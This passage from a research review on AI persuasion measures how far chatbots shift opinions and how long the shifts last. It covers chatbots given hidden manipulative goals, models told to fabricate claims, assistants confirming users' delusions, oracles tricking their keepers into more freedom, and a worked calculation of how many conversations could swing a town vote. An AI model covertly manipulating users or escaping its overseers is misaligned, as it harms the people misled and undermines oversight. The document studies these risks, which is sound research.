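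In the fourth experiment, a chatbot competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the chatbot by 21.3 pence, again relative to a control conversation. The effect thus extends from ratings to real money, though people may be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

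### True claims and false ones

The unrestricted chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

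These are correlations, because nobody assigned listeners to hear true or false claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) came closer to doing this in an earlier set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. In one condition, they told a model to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how lies affect persuasion.

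The same experiments give clearer evidence that optimizing an AI for persuasion could make it less accurate. Of eight strategies, instructing the model to rely on facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But when one version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Rewarding a system only for changing minds would do nothing to correct this. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Lin and colleagues also found in 2025 that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

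The results are hard to reconcile with the fully rational listeners assumed by the Bayesian cap on persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, chatbots argued for positions assigned in advance, on a politically balanced set of issues, and moved people toward the assigned side by an average of 9.4 points. Listeners who knew about the assignment and allowed for it would have found some arguments stronger than expected and others weaker, so their opinions should have moved by about zero on average over hundreds of issues. The test is inexact because an opinion about a policy is not a probability, and participants may not have realized that the chatbot had been assigned a side. Still, they behaved more like the town's trusting residents, who take each message as an honest report, than like its rational ones.

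Participants weren't completely trusting, however. The effect in the 2026 experiments rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, so tripling again to 111 might add only another 4. People also discount sources they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that, in conversations meant to correct economic misconceptions, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A realistic model of listeners could therefore let them discount a source whose motives they suspect, but it shouldn't assume that they can tell which of its claims are false.

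### What personal information adds

Giving models personal information about participants made them only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on demographic and political data as well. On average this raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 points, and no method raised it by more than 1. By contrast, the effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of their training were 3.5 points apart. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive.

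Targeted interventions still have advantages over broadcasts. A chatbot with no prior information about its user still responds to what she has just typed. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation moved people by about 10 points, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them by about 7. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, but the 2025 experiments, which were very large, found one with two different models. Separate channels also let an optimizer push different residents in different directions.

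### Chatbots with hidden goals

Akbulut and colleagues tested chatbots with covert goals, whereas the chatbots in the political experiments argued openly. The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned the other way changed sides after talking to one of the chatbots with covert goals or reading the written cards.

| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
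|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards were also one-sided, so these figures show how much better a conversation works than one-sided text, not the conversation's whole effect. Hackenburg and colleagues used a neutral control, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare. Health is the only subject in which the instruction to manipulate significantly raised the number of people who changed sides. It is also the subject in which the chatbot without that instruction did no better than the cards, perhaps because participants found it repetitive or because the cards took the form of customer reviews.

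Actions changed less than beliefs. On public policy, 34% of people who read the cards signed a petition for the side the cards favoured, compared with 39–40% of those who talked to the chatbot, but donations did not differ significantly. In the investment task, the share who staked a bonus on their chosen strategy rose from 52% to 60–62%. Nothing people did about the supplements changed significantly. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an influence gain measured in one country may not hold in another.

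In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on matters such as loneliness, investing or data privacy. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden goal, such as making the user depend on it. In others its goal was benign or it had none. A harmful goal doubled the odds that someone moved toward the harmful belief. Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction and the median change was near zero, so it does not show a larger gain in influence than in the political experiments.

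Their data also show that it is hard to tell from a conversation how far it moved someone. Four language models read the transcripts and predicted each person's change in opinion. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes and were typically off by 20 points, when the changes themselves varied by about 22. Adding demographic details and personality scores did not reliably improve the predictions. An optimizer steering particular individuals would therefore do better to ask them what they think than to guess from the chat.

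### Gain and persistence in numbers

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again five to ten months after the conversation, in most cases about ten. Among the conversations followed up, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, participants got a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The follow-up was not preregistered, but people who had talked to a chatbot were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

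In this reference's terms, one conversation has an influence gain of 12.9 points and a persistence of about 14% over ten months. The persistence is much less certain than the gain. The margin of error on the effect after ten months runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so persistence could be anywhere from 3% to 26%.

If 5% of a population has one such conversation, its average opinion moves by

$$0.05 \times 12.9 \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

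at once, and ten months later by

$$0.05 \times 1.9 \approx 0.1 \text{ points}.$$

Timing matters most for the bridge campaign in this calculation. To raise the town's average from 46 to 50 on the day of the vote, an AI would need to hold the conversation with 31% of residents just beforehand, fewer than the 40% who already use the assistant. If it held the conversations ten months earlier, even talking to every resident would leave the average below 48 on the day of the vote.

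### Why monthly conversations can't simply be added up

An obvious remedy for fading is to repeat the conversation. Suppose that each one adds 12.9 points and that the shift decays exponentially, losing the same share every month. If 1.9 points remain after ten months, the monthly persistence $\rho$ satisfies

$$\rho^{10} = \frac{1.9}{12.9}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho \approx 0.83.$$

With one conversation a month, the total shift then approaches

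$$\frac{12.9}{1-\rho} \approx 74 \text{ points}.$$

This would raise a resident's score from 46 to 120 on a scale that ends at 100. Given the margin of error on the ten-month effect, the total increase could be anywhere from 44 to 101 points.

The exponential curve is one possible source of error. It implies that 83% of the effect survives the first month, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments only 36–42% did. If the two studies are comparable, opinions fall back quickly at first and slowly afterwards. That would happen if people differ in how strongly they are anchored, because those with strong anchors would return within weeks and the rest would take much longer. In a curve that fits both studies, 57% of the shift disappears within a month and the remainder shrinks by about 10% a month. Using this curve barely fixes the calculation, because monthly conversations would still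 add up to 62 points.

The main problem is the assumption that the tenth conversation moves someone as far as the first. Each conversation might instead close the same fraction of the remaining distance to 100, as in the linear models where the AI is one more speaker. With the exponential curve, a resident who starts at 46 would then settle about 35 points higher instead of 74. The 2025 experiments give this version some support, because the most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points overall but 26.5 points on people who initially disagreed. It may also be that a repeated conversation only reminds people of arguments they have already heard, in which case the shift would never exceed 12.9 points.

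None of these totals rests on a test of repeated persuasive conversations. The *Talk2AI* dataset (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) doesn't supply one, although its 770 Italian adults discussed the same topic with the same chatbot in four weekly sessions. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so there is no untreated group for comparison, and opinion change was measured by asking people how much the conversation had altered their views. The dataset also includes only people who completed all four sessions, out of 2,644 who registered.

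### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a different kind of repeated persuasion. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only in passing and when it fit naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

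The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Limited reach explains part of the difference. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks basic income had come up with only a third of the group. They then added an economic news story and suggested questions to the app to give the subject more chances to come up. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered it. If those people did not change at all, the effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark evidently has a much weaker effect than a discussion.

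Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing. This is only weak evidence against the idea that small nudges steadily accumulate, because the average user encountered the subject just two or three times.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. This argument is convincing when the assistant has to raise the subject, but less so for the bridge measure, which 400 residents ask about of their own accord. A smaller test in the same project comes closer to their situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that had secret instructions to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that remained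 three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore work reasonably well once the user has chosen the subject.

About 216 of the assistant's users would vote no. If an open conversation wins over 21% of them, the measure gains 45 votes, more than the 41 it needs. The covert method would win over 1%, or two votes. However, the open conversation moved opponents of basic income only about half as far as it moved supporters. Adjusting for this reduces the gain from 45 votes to roughly 28, and the measure fails. People with more extreme starting views also moved less, if anything. This is more consistent with listeners discounting messages far from their own views than with the 2025 result for people who disagreed.

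### What is missing from a one-to-one trial

Nearly all these participants volunteered for paid online studies and kept talking because that was the task. Velez and colleagues' participants were voters who used the assistant in their daily lives, but they were also paid to use it regularly. People who would never join such a study may respond differently, and without payment they can simply end the conversation. Estimating how often such conversations take place, and with whom, requires other evidence.

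Each participant also faced one persuader at a time. In a real campaign, an opposing assistant might talk to the same person next, and two shifts of 12.9 points in opposite directions could cancel out, leaving no net movement. To test this, researchers would have to expose the same people to both assistants, in varying order, and wait before the final measurement.

The trials also don't allow neighbours to respond, and their reaction could enlarge or shrink the effect on the town. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow (2025)* gives a hint of how this might work. Participants heard an AI argue about eating habits, in most conditions alongside a second AI that played a fellow listener. If participants had first made friendly small talk with this listener and it then stayed unconvinced, their attitudes changed less than those of participants with no second listener. A convinced listener did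 not produce significantly more change than having no second listener. If human companions have the same effect, a few visible sceptics could reduce an AI's effect, while visible converts might add little to it. But the listener in this experiment was an AI with a scripted opinion, whereas neighbours can argue back and will keep seeing each other afterwards.

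## Measurements on deployed platforms and chatbots

Most participants in the persuasion experiments talked to a chatbot because researchers paid them to. A large platform already has millions of users, and it can change what all of them see by changing its algorithm. To measure the effect of such a change, researchers have to compare users who experienced it with similar users who did not.

### Performative power

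Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this comparison into a measure of a firm's ability to steer its users. Let $z(u)$ describe what user $u$ does under the present algorithm, such as how many minutes of political video she watches a day. Let $z_f(u)$ be what she would do under a different algorithm $f$. The firm's performative power is

$$P = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}\big(z(u),\,z_f(u)\big)\big].$$

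For each algorithm in the set $\mathcal F$ that the firm could deploy, the formula averages how far users' behaviour would move. $P$ is the largest of these averages. An investigator must choose which behaviour and algorithms to consider, but needn't know the firm's objective or who its competitors are.

The formula measures how much each person's opinion changes, regardless of direction. If a new ranking raised half the town's support for the bridge by 10 points and lowered the other half's by 10, $P$ would be at least 10, even though average support hadn't changed. The formula also covers only a single change of algorithm, so it doesn't show how long the effect would last.

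A firm that predicts its users' behaviour can reduce its errors in two ways. It can *learn*, by fitting its algorithm to users as they are, or *steer*, by choosing an algorithm that makes users easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that

$$\text{loss after learning} \;\le\; \text{loss after steering} + 4LP,$$

where $L$ is the most that the firm's loss on a user can change when her behaviour changes by one unit. Any algorithm moves users by at most $P$ on average from where they are now, so the populations under two different algorithms are at most $2P$ apart. Judging an algorithm on the wrong population therefore misstates its loss by at most $2LP$. The proof does this twice, once for each of the two algorithms. If $P$ is 0.01 and $L$ is 1, steering can't reduce the average loss by more than 0.04.

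A firm with little performative power therefore has little reason to steer if its objective is an average over users. The result of a vote isn't such an average. Forty-one extra votes in a town of 1,000 change the average by only 0.041, but they could decide whether the bridge measure passes, which might be all a firm cares about.

### Personalization, outside options and competition

Hardt and colleagues also ask what makes a firm powerful. They model people who adapt to an algorithm to get something from it, such as video makers who want a platform to promote their work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that video lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 60 minutes and that each maker would add up to 10 minutes to get promoted. If the platform promotes every video of at least 30 minutes, only makers whose videos run between 20 and 30 minutes change anything. They are a sixth of the total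 and add 5 minutes on average, so the average change across all makers is about 0.8 minutes. If the platform can set a separate minimum for each maker, 10 minutes above the current length of her videos, everyone adds 10 minutes.

An outside option reduces this power. If makers could get a benefit worth 7 of those 10 minutes elsewhere without changing their videos, the platform could demand only 3. Competition can eliminate the power. When two platforms offer exactly the same service, makers choose whichever demands less, until both demand the least they can sustain and neither can make anyone do more. The power returns if the platforms coordinate.

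Competition works here because makers can see what each platform demands. But a resident who doesn't know that her assistant leans toward yes has no reason to switch to another. Several assistants that leaned the same way could also have the same effect as coordinated firms, even if their developers had no agreement.

### Moving a search result

Performative power is a maximum, so the measured effect of any one change gives a lower bound on it. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured such effects on Google and Bing without the companies' help. They wrote a browser extension that could change the results page in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly either left the page alone or made one of several changes, such as swapping two results or hiding advertisements. Eighty-five people used it between September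 2023 and January 2024. They made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable and nearly 99% were on Google.

Google's first result got 43% of clicks in its normal position and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a relative drop of 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its share of clicks by 63%. On searches that normally show a shopping box, the combination of advertisements, the box and a one-place demotion reduced that share by 66%.

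Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, although Google's original top result got more clicks in that position than its replacements did. A system that learned only from clicks could therefore treat the effect of its own ranking on clicks as evidence that the ranking was right.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show how to estimate the effect on a business from the effect on clicks. Suppose a shopping site gets 80% of its referrals from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. They estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's referral traffic with small changes to its results page.

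This early measurement involved a small group of people whom the researchers had recruited personally, and it measured the effect of occasional changes on people who trusted the search engine. People presumably click on the first result partly because it is usually a good one, and a search engine that kept putting poor results first might lose that trust. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided large changes for a similar reason. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the European Commission's case against Google, had to stop after a week because users reacted to the worse results.

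Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a larger experiment on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above many of its search results. They recruited more than 1,000 people and randomly hid the summaries from some of them for two weeks. They report in ProMarket that an AI Overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches that ended without a click by 34.5%.

This result helps check a study that had no randomization. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The rate was 47% lower with an AI Overview, but this could have been because Google shows summaries mainly for questions that need only a short answer. The experiment suggests that the summaries caused much of the difference, which the original data alone could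 not establish.

The Washington Post tested AI answers on its search page in late 2024, with 37,561 readers. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and also increased their shared consumption of information.

All these studies measured where people went or what they read. Most field experiments on whether such changes also affect people's opinions concern social media feeds.

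### Feeds: what people saw and what they believed

Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and could not block publication of the results. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed 23,377 users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics.

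Later studies worked without the platforms' cooperation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. One experiment pushed down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and another added more of them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to one of two feeds that X already offered, algorithmic or chronological. They paid users to stay on the assigned feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. The changes included promoting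 constructive posts and adding news from reliable sources.

Several of these studies measured *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one.

| Experiment | What people saw or did | What they believed or felt |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed | Much less time on the platforms; more political and more untrustworthy content | No significant change |
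| Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded posts | Like-minded sources supplied 36% of views instead of 54% | No measurable change on eight attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 91% less exposure to such posts; no significant change in engagement | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | More engagement; more conservative accounts followed | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current news; no change in affective polarization |
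| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched off | No significant change in engagement or in accounts followed | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues: five alternative algorithms | 0.32 minutes a day more on X, 0.37 less on Facebook, 0.2 less on Reddit | Affective polarization down by 0.03 standard deviations; no effect on news knowledge or empathy for the other side |

Large changes in what people saw often had little or no effect on what they believed. But a null result rules out only effects that the study was large enough to detect. Nyhan and colleagues could exclude effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues detected a change less than a quarter of that size, so a similar change on Facebook in 2020 could have gone unnoticed. Political posts were also only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so most of the feed had no obvious bearing on political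 attitudes.

The longer experiments did not find larger effects. A week with fewer hostile posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, while months of the alternative algorithms narrowed the gap between feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. If every week had added as much as the first, the change after months would have been far larger. The comparison is loose, because the studies changed different posts and Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones. Still, the results are a better fit for a model in which the effect of a steady input levels off than for one in which small nudges keep adding up.

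### Why switching an algorithm off may not undo its effect

In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted some of their political opinions, but moving people the other way had little effect. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who moved also became less favourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The group that moved the other way was three times as large, so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference.

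The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations, whose share fell from 27% to 11%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed. Among people the researchers moved to the algorithm, 11.7% then began following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the people who were moved had gone back to the chronological feed at the end, 9 percentage points more of its posts would have come from conservative accounts.

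In the linear models, an intervention ends when the optimizer stops sending messages. On X, the algorithm also changed whom people listen to, which corresponds to changing the matrix $A$, and that change remains after the algorithm is switched off. This would explain why switching it off on X had no effect, and perhaps why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram, where everyone had started with the algorithm.

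The explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and later off, so the evidence of persistence comes from comparing two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and heavier users of X. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

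The experiment also gives a rough lower bound on X's performative power over one opinion. Moving chronological users to the algorithm changed their average view of the Trump investigations by 5.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 10.2. They were only 24% of participants. Across all participants, switching everyone to the algorithm would therefore have changed the average by about

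$$0.24 \times 5.5 \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A ranking designed to change opinions might shift them more, but the experiment doesn't show that X designed this one for that purpose. The posts it promoted had several times as many likes and comments as those in the chronological feed, so the political shift could be a by-product of selecting for engagement. According to an earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite, Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, before Elon Musk owned the platform.

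### When everyone's feed changes at once

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. Everyone else went on posting as before. If a platform changed its algorithm for everybody, the change would also affect participants' friends and might alter what people post.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every resident has a susceptibility of $\lambda$ and listens to the town's average opinion, and that a new feed adds $b$ points each week to the opinion of anyone who uses it. If one resident gets the new feed, the town's average hardly moves, and she settles $b$ points higher. If everyone gets it, the average shift $m$ satisfies

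$$m = \lambda m + b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{b}{1-\lambda}.$$

The effect on the town is twice what an experiment on one resident would find if susceptibility is 0.5, and ten times if it is 0.9. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations could become 0.06 or 0.3, depending on how much people influence one another. Other reactions could shrink the effect, such as activists working harder to reach an audience that the algorithm had taken from them.

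The effect on what people post could also be large. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that users felt worse about the other political side after reading posts chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm than after reading a chronological feed. If such posts get more attention, people have a reason to write more of them. An experiment that changes only some readers' feeds can't detect this effect on what people write.

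*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) tries to estimate the effect on a whole system. It finds that a chronological feed would make political debate less segregated, but this result comes from a model, not from a platform that made the switch. The result is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding of no effect on individuals' affective polarization, since people can mix more without liking each other any better.

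Platforms could test such effects directly. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that platforms constantly run large experiments but usually don't disclose them, and collaborations like Meta's are rare. It recommends open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build working feeds and moderation tools and test them on real users. If a community adopted such a feed together, it might provide evidence unavailable from experiments on scattered individuals.

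### What a million and a half conversations show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often an assistant might leave people *situationally disempowered*. They define this as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acting against their own values. The study had no comparison group.

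A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for each of these. A language model rated every relevant conversation from none to severe. For beliefs, "severe" meant the assistant confirmed a delusion or made up information. For actions, it meant the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

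Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

The rates varied greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations on software, which made up around 40% of use. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the rates in subjects where people are most likely to ask what to think or do.

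The study also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the assistant had written. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

Most of the distortion came from the assistant endorsing what users already believed, including elaborate theories about people spying on them, rather than inventing something new. In the most common pattern, users sought this confirmation and built on it. An assistant that agrees with everyone pushes different people in different directions, so it could increase the spread of opinion in a population without changing the average. These data are therefore better evidence of harm to individuals than of steering toward a particular outcome.

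These measurements bear on one number in Oberman's model of reliance, the approval that an AI loses at first by building reliance. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. If approval really rises when an assistant encourages deference, the AI could lose no approval at first, or even gain some, and short sessions would give no protection. But the higher ratings may instead come from people who want confirmation and rate generously, and comparing ratings can't separate the two explanations.

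### What is missing without a comparison group

A transcript can show that a chatbot endorsed a user's belief, but not what the user would have believed without the chatbot. Someone who tells a chatbot that her colleagues are following her may have believed it for months. Without the chatbot, she might have recovered, or she might have found a forum that agreed with her even more strongly.

Sharma and colleagues describe their rates of actual harm as probable lower bounds, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so. That is reasonable for the number of conversations in which harm occurred, but the rates may still overstate the harm the assistant caused, since some of the people harmed would have made the same mistakes without it.

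Trends have the same problem. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New versions of Claude came out around then, but different people may also have been submitting ratings, or users may have started trusting AI with more personal matters. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any cause.

An AI company could answer some of these questions by giving randomly chosen users a version of the assistant that agrees less readily, and surveying them and a comparison group of users months later. The feed experiments show that this is practical, and that the survey is necessary because people's use of a system can change a lot without their opinions changing.

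### How many people AI reaches

Data on reach can put an upper bound on a campaign's direct effects, even without a comparison group. If a covert campaign reaches one voter in 1,000, and each voter it reaches moves by 12.9 points, as people did after a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, the average across all voters moves by about 0.01 points. A campaign that few people see can matter only if those few influence many others or the vote is extremely close.

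In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues judged that people use AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet on a wide scale. However, the investigations they reviewed cover only the covert campaigns that were discovered, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to find. Their figure of about 1% for AI's share of misleading content also leaves out unrecognized AI text and slanted messages that contain no false claims.

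Assistants reach far more people, because the users come to them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 21% of US adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterms. At that rate, the town in the bridge vote would have 210 users instead of the assumed 400, and about 113 opponents of the measure would consult an assistant. If an open argument won over 21% of them, as a single conversation did in the experiment on basic income, the measure would gain 24 of the 41 votes it needs.

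The survey shows that a slanted assistant would not have to raise the subject itself with everyone. Having to do so was the main obstacle in the eight-week experiment with a covertly slanted assistant. The survey doesn't show that AI changed any of these people's votes. They may have asked only when the polls closed, or consulted a newspaper as well, and the figure includes people who only planned to use AI.

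Studies published since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* give little reason to change its judgment about covert campaigns. The results from X do weaken the broader inference that AI systems in use have had no measurable effect on political opinion. The posts in that experiment came from ordinary accounts and the algorithm only chose which ones to show, so a count of AI-generated posts would have missed the algorithm's effect.

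## Claims about steering whole societies, tested against the conditions

Public arguments about AI go well beyond search results and news feeds, to whether a system could steer a whole society. Four claims come up repeatedly. Two are reassuring: that an AI can't steer anyone if it only gives advice, and that steering a society would mean moving most of its people. The other two are alarming: that a sufficiently persuasive AI could win over a population by talk alone, and that humanity could lose its influence gradually without anyone manipulating it. Each needs its own premises:

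| Claim | Effect | Reach | Persistence | Knowledge | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone can't steer | Readers can ignore the answers | The AI has no channel except its answers | Following advice doesn't become a habit | None | In a weaker version, the AI gains nothing from what readers do |
| Talk alone could win a population | Messages move most people a long way | People give the AI enough of their time | Shifts last, or the AI can keep renewing them | The AI can find out what moves whom | The AI gains from mass support |
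| Influence could drain away gradually | AI replaces people whom institutions now need | Replacement extends to the economy, culture and the state | People can't get the lost influence back | None | Firms, states and individuals each gain by adopting AI |
| Steering means moving most people | Outcomes follow majority opinion | No small group or rule decides instead | A result lasts only as long as the opinion behind it | Nobody can tell in advance who will be decisive | None |

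### An AI that only answers questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, found that "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, would be difficult to control. This is despite an oracle having no money, machines or network access, so that it can affect the world only through a person who reads its answer and decides what to do. That person can reject an answer they distrust, but one worry is that a skilled oracle could trick or bribe its keepers into giving it more freedom.

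The claim is wrong about effect, because an oracle can affect the world without any such trick. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. If nobody acted on the answers, the oracle would be harmless but useless. Readers can also lose the habit of ignoring advice, as in Oberman's model of reliance.

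A better version of the claim is that an oracle has no incentive to steer its readers if it gains nothing from what they do. Whether it gains anything depends on how its designers score it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a remedy, the *counterfactual oracle*, which has no incentive to influence readers because its reward depends on how accurate its answer would be if nobody read it.

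A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to defeat the bridge measure, but its forecast can still do so. In the earlier example with several self-fulfilling forecasts, the measure gets 30% after any forecast up to 45%, and its share then rises steadily to 60% at a forecast of 55%. If 51% would vote yes without a forecast, the oracle reports 51%. Once the town hears that forecast, the measure gets only 48% and fails.

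Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world, since whoever asked the question was always going to read the answer. He proposes an oracle that instead reports a range, determined in advance by a fixed rule. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from what would happen without an answer to the value that repeated forecasting settles on. In the example, a forecast of 51% leads to 48%, 48% leads to 39%, and 39% leads to 30%, so the oracle reports "30% to 51%". If residents respond to the midpoint, the measure gets 30% and still fails. Heitzig's rule removes the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling answers, but he deliberately does not try to remove its influence.

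The most developed current case for a safe oracle is also about incentives. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from what happens after people use its predictions. The data distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that the predictor treats human goals as facts to explain without adopting them. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such coordinated errors are rare among possible predictors and that nothing in training favours them. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

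Their guarantee does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor or build it into an agent. A campaign manager with an incentive to win votes could ask the predictor which message would win over each resident, then send those messages. Their design includes a guardrail that withholds answers likely to cause specified harms, but it would stop the manager only if winning votes this way counted as one of those harms.

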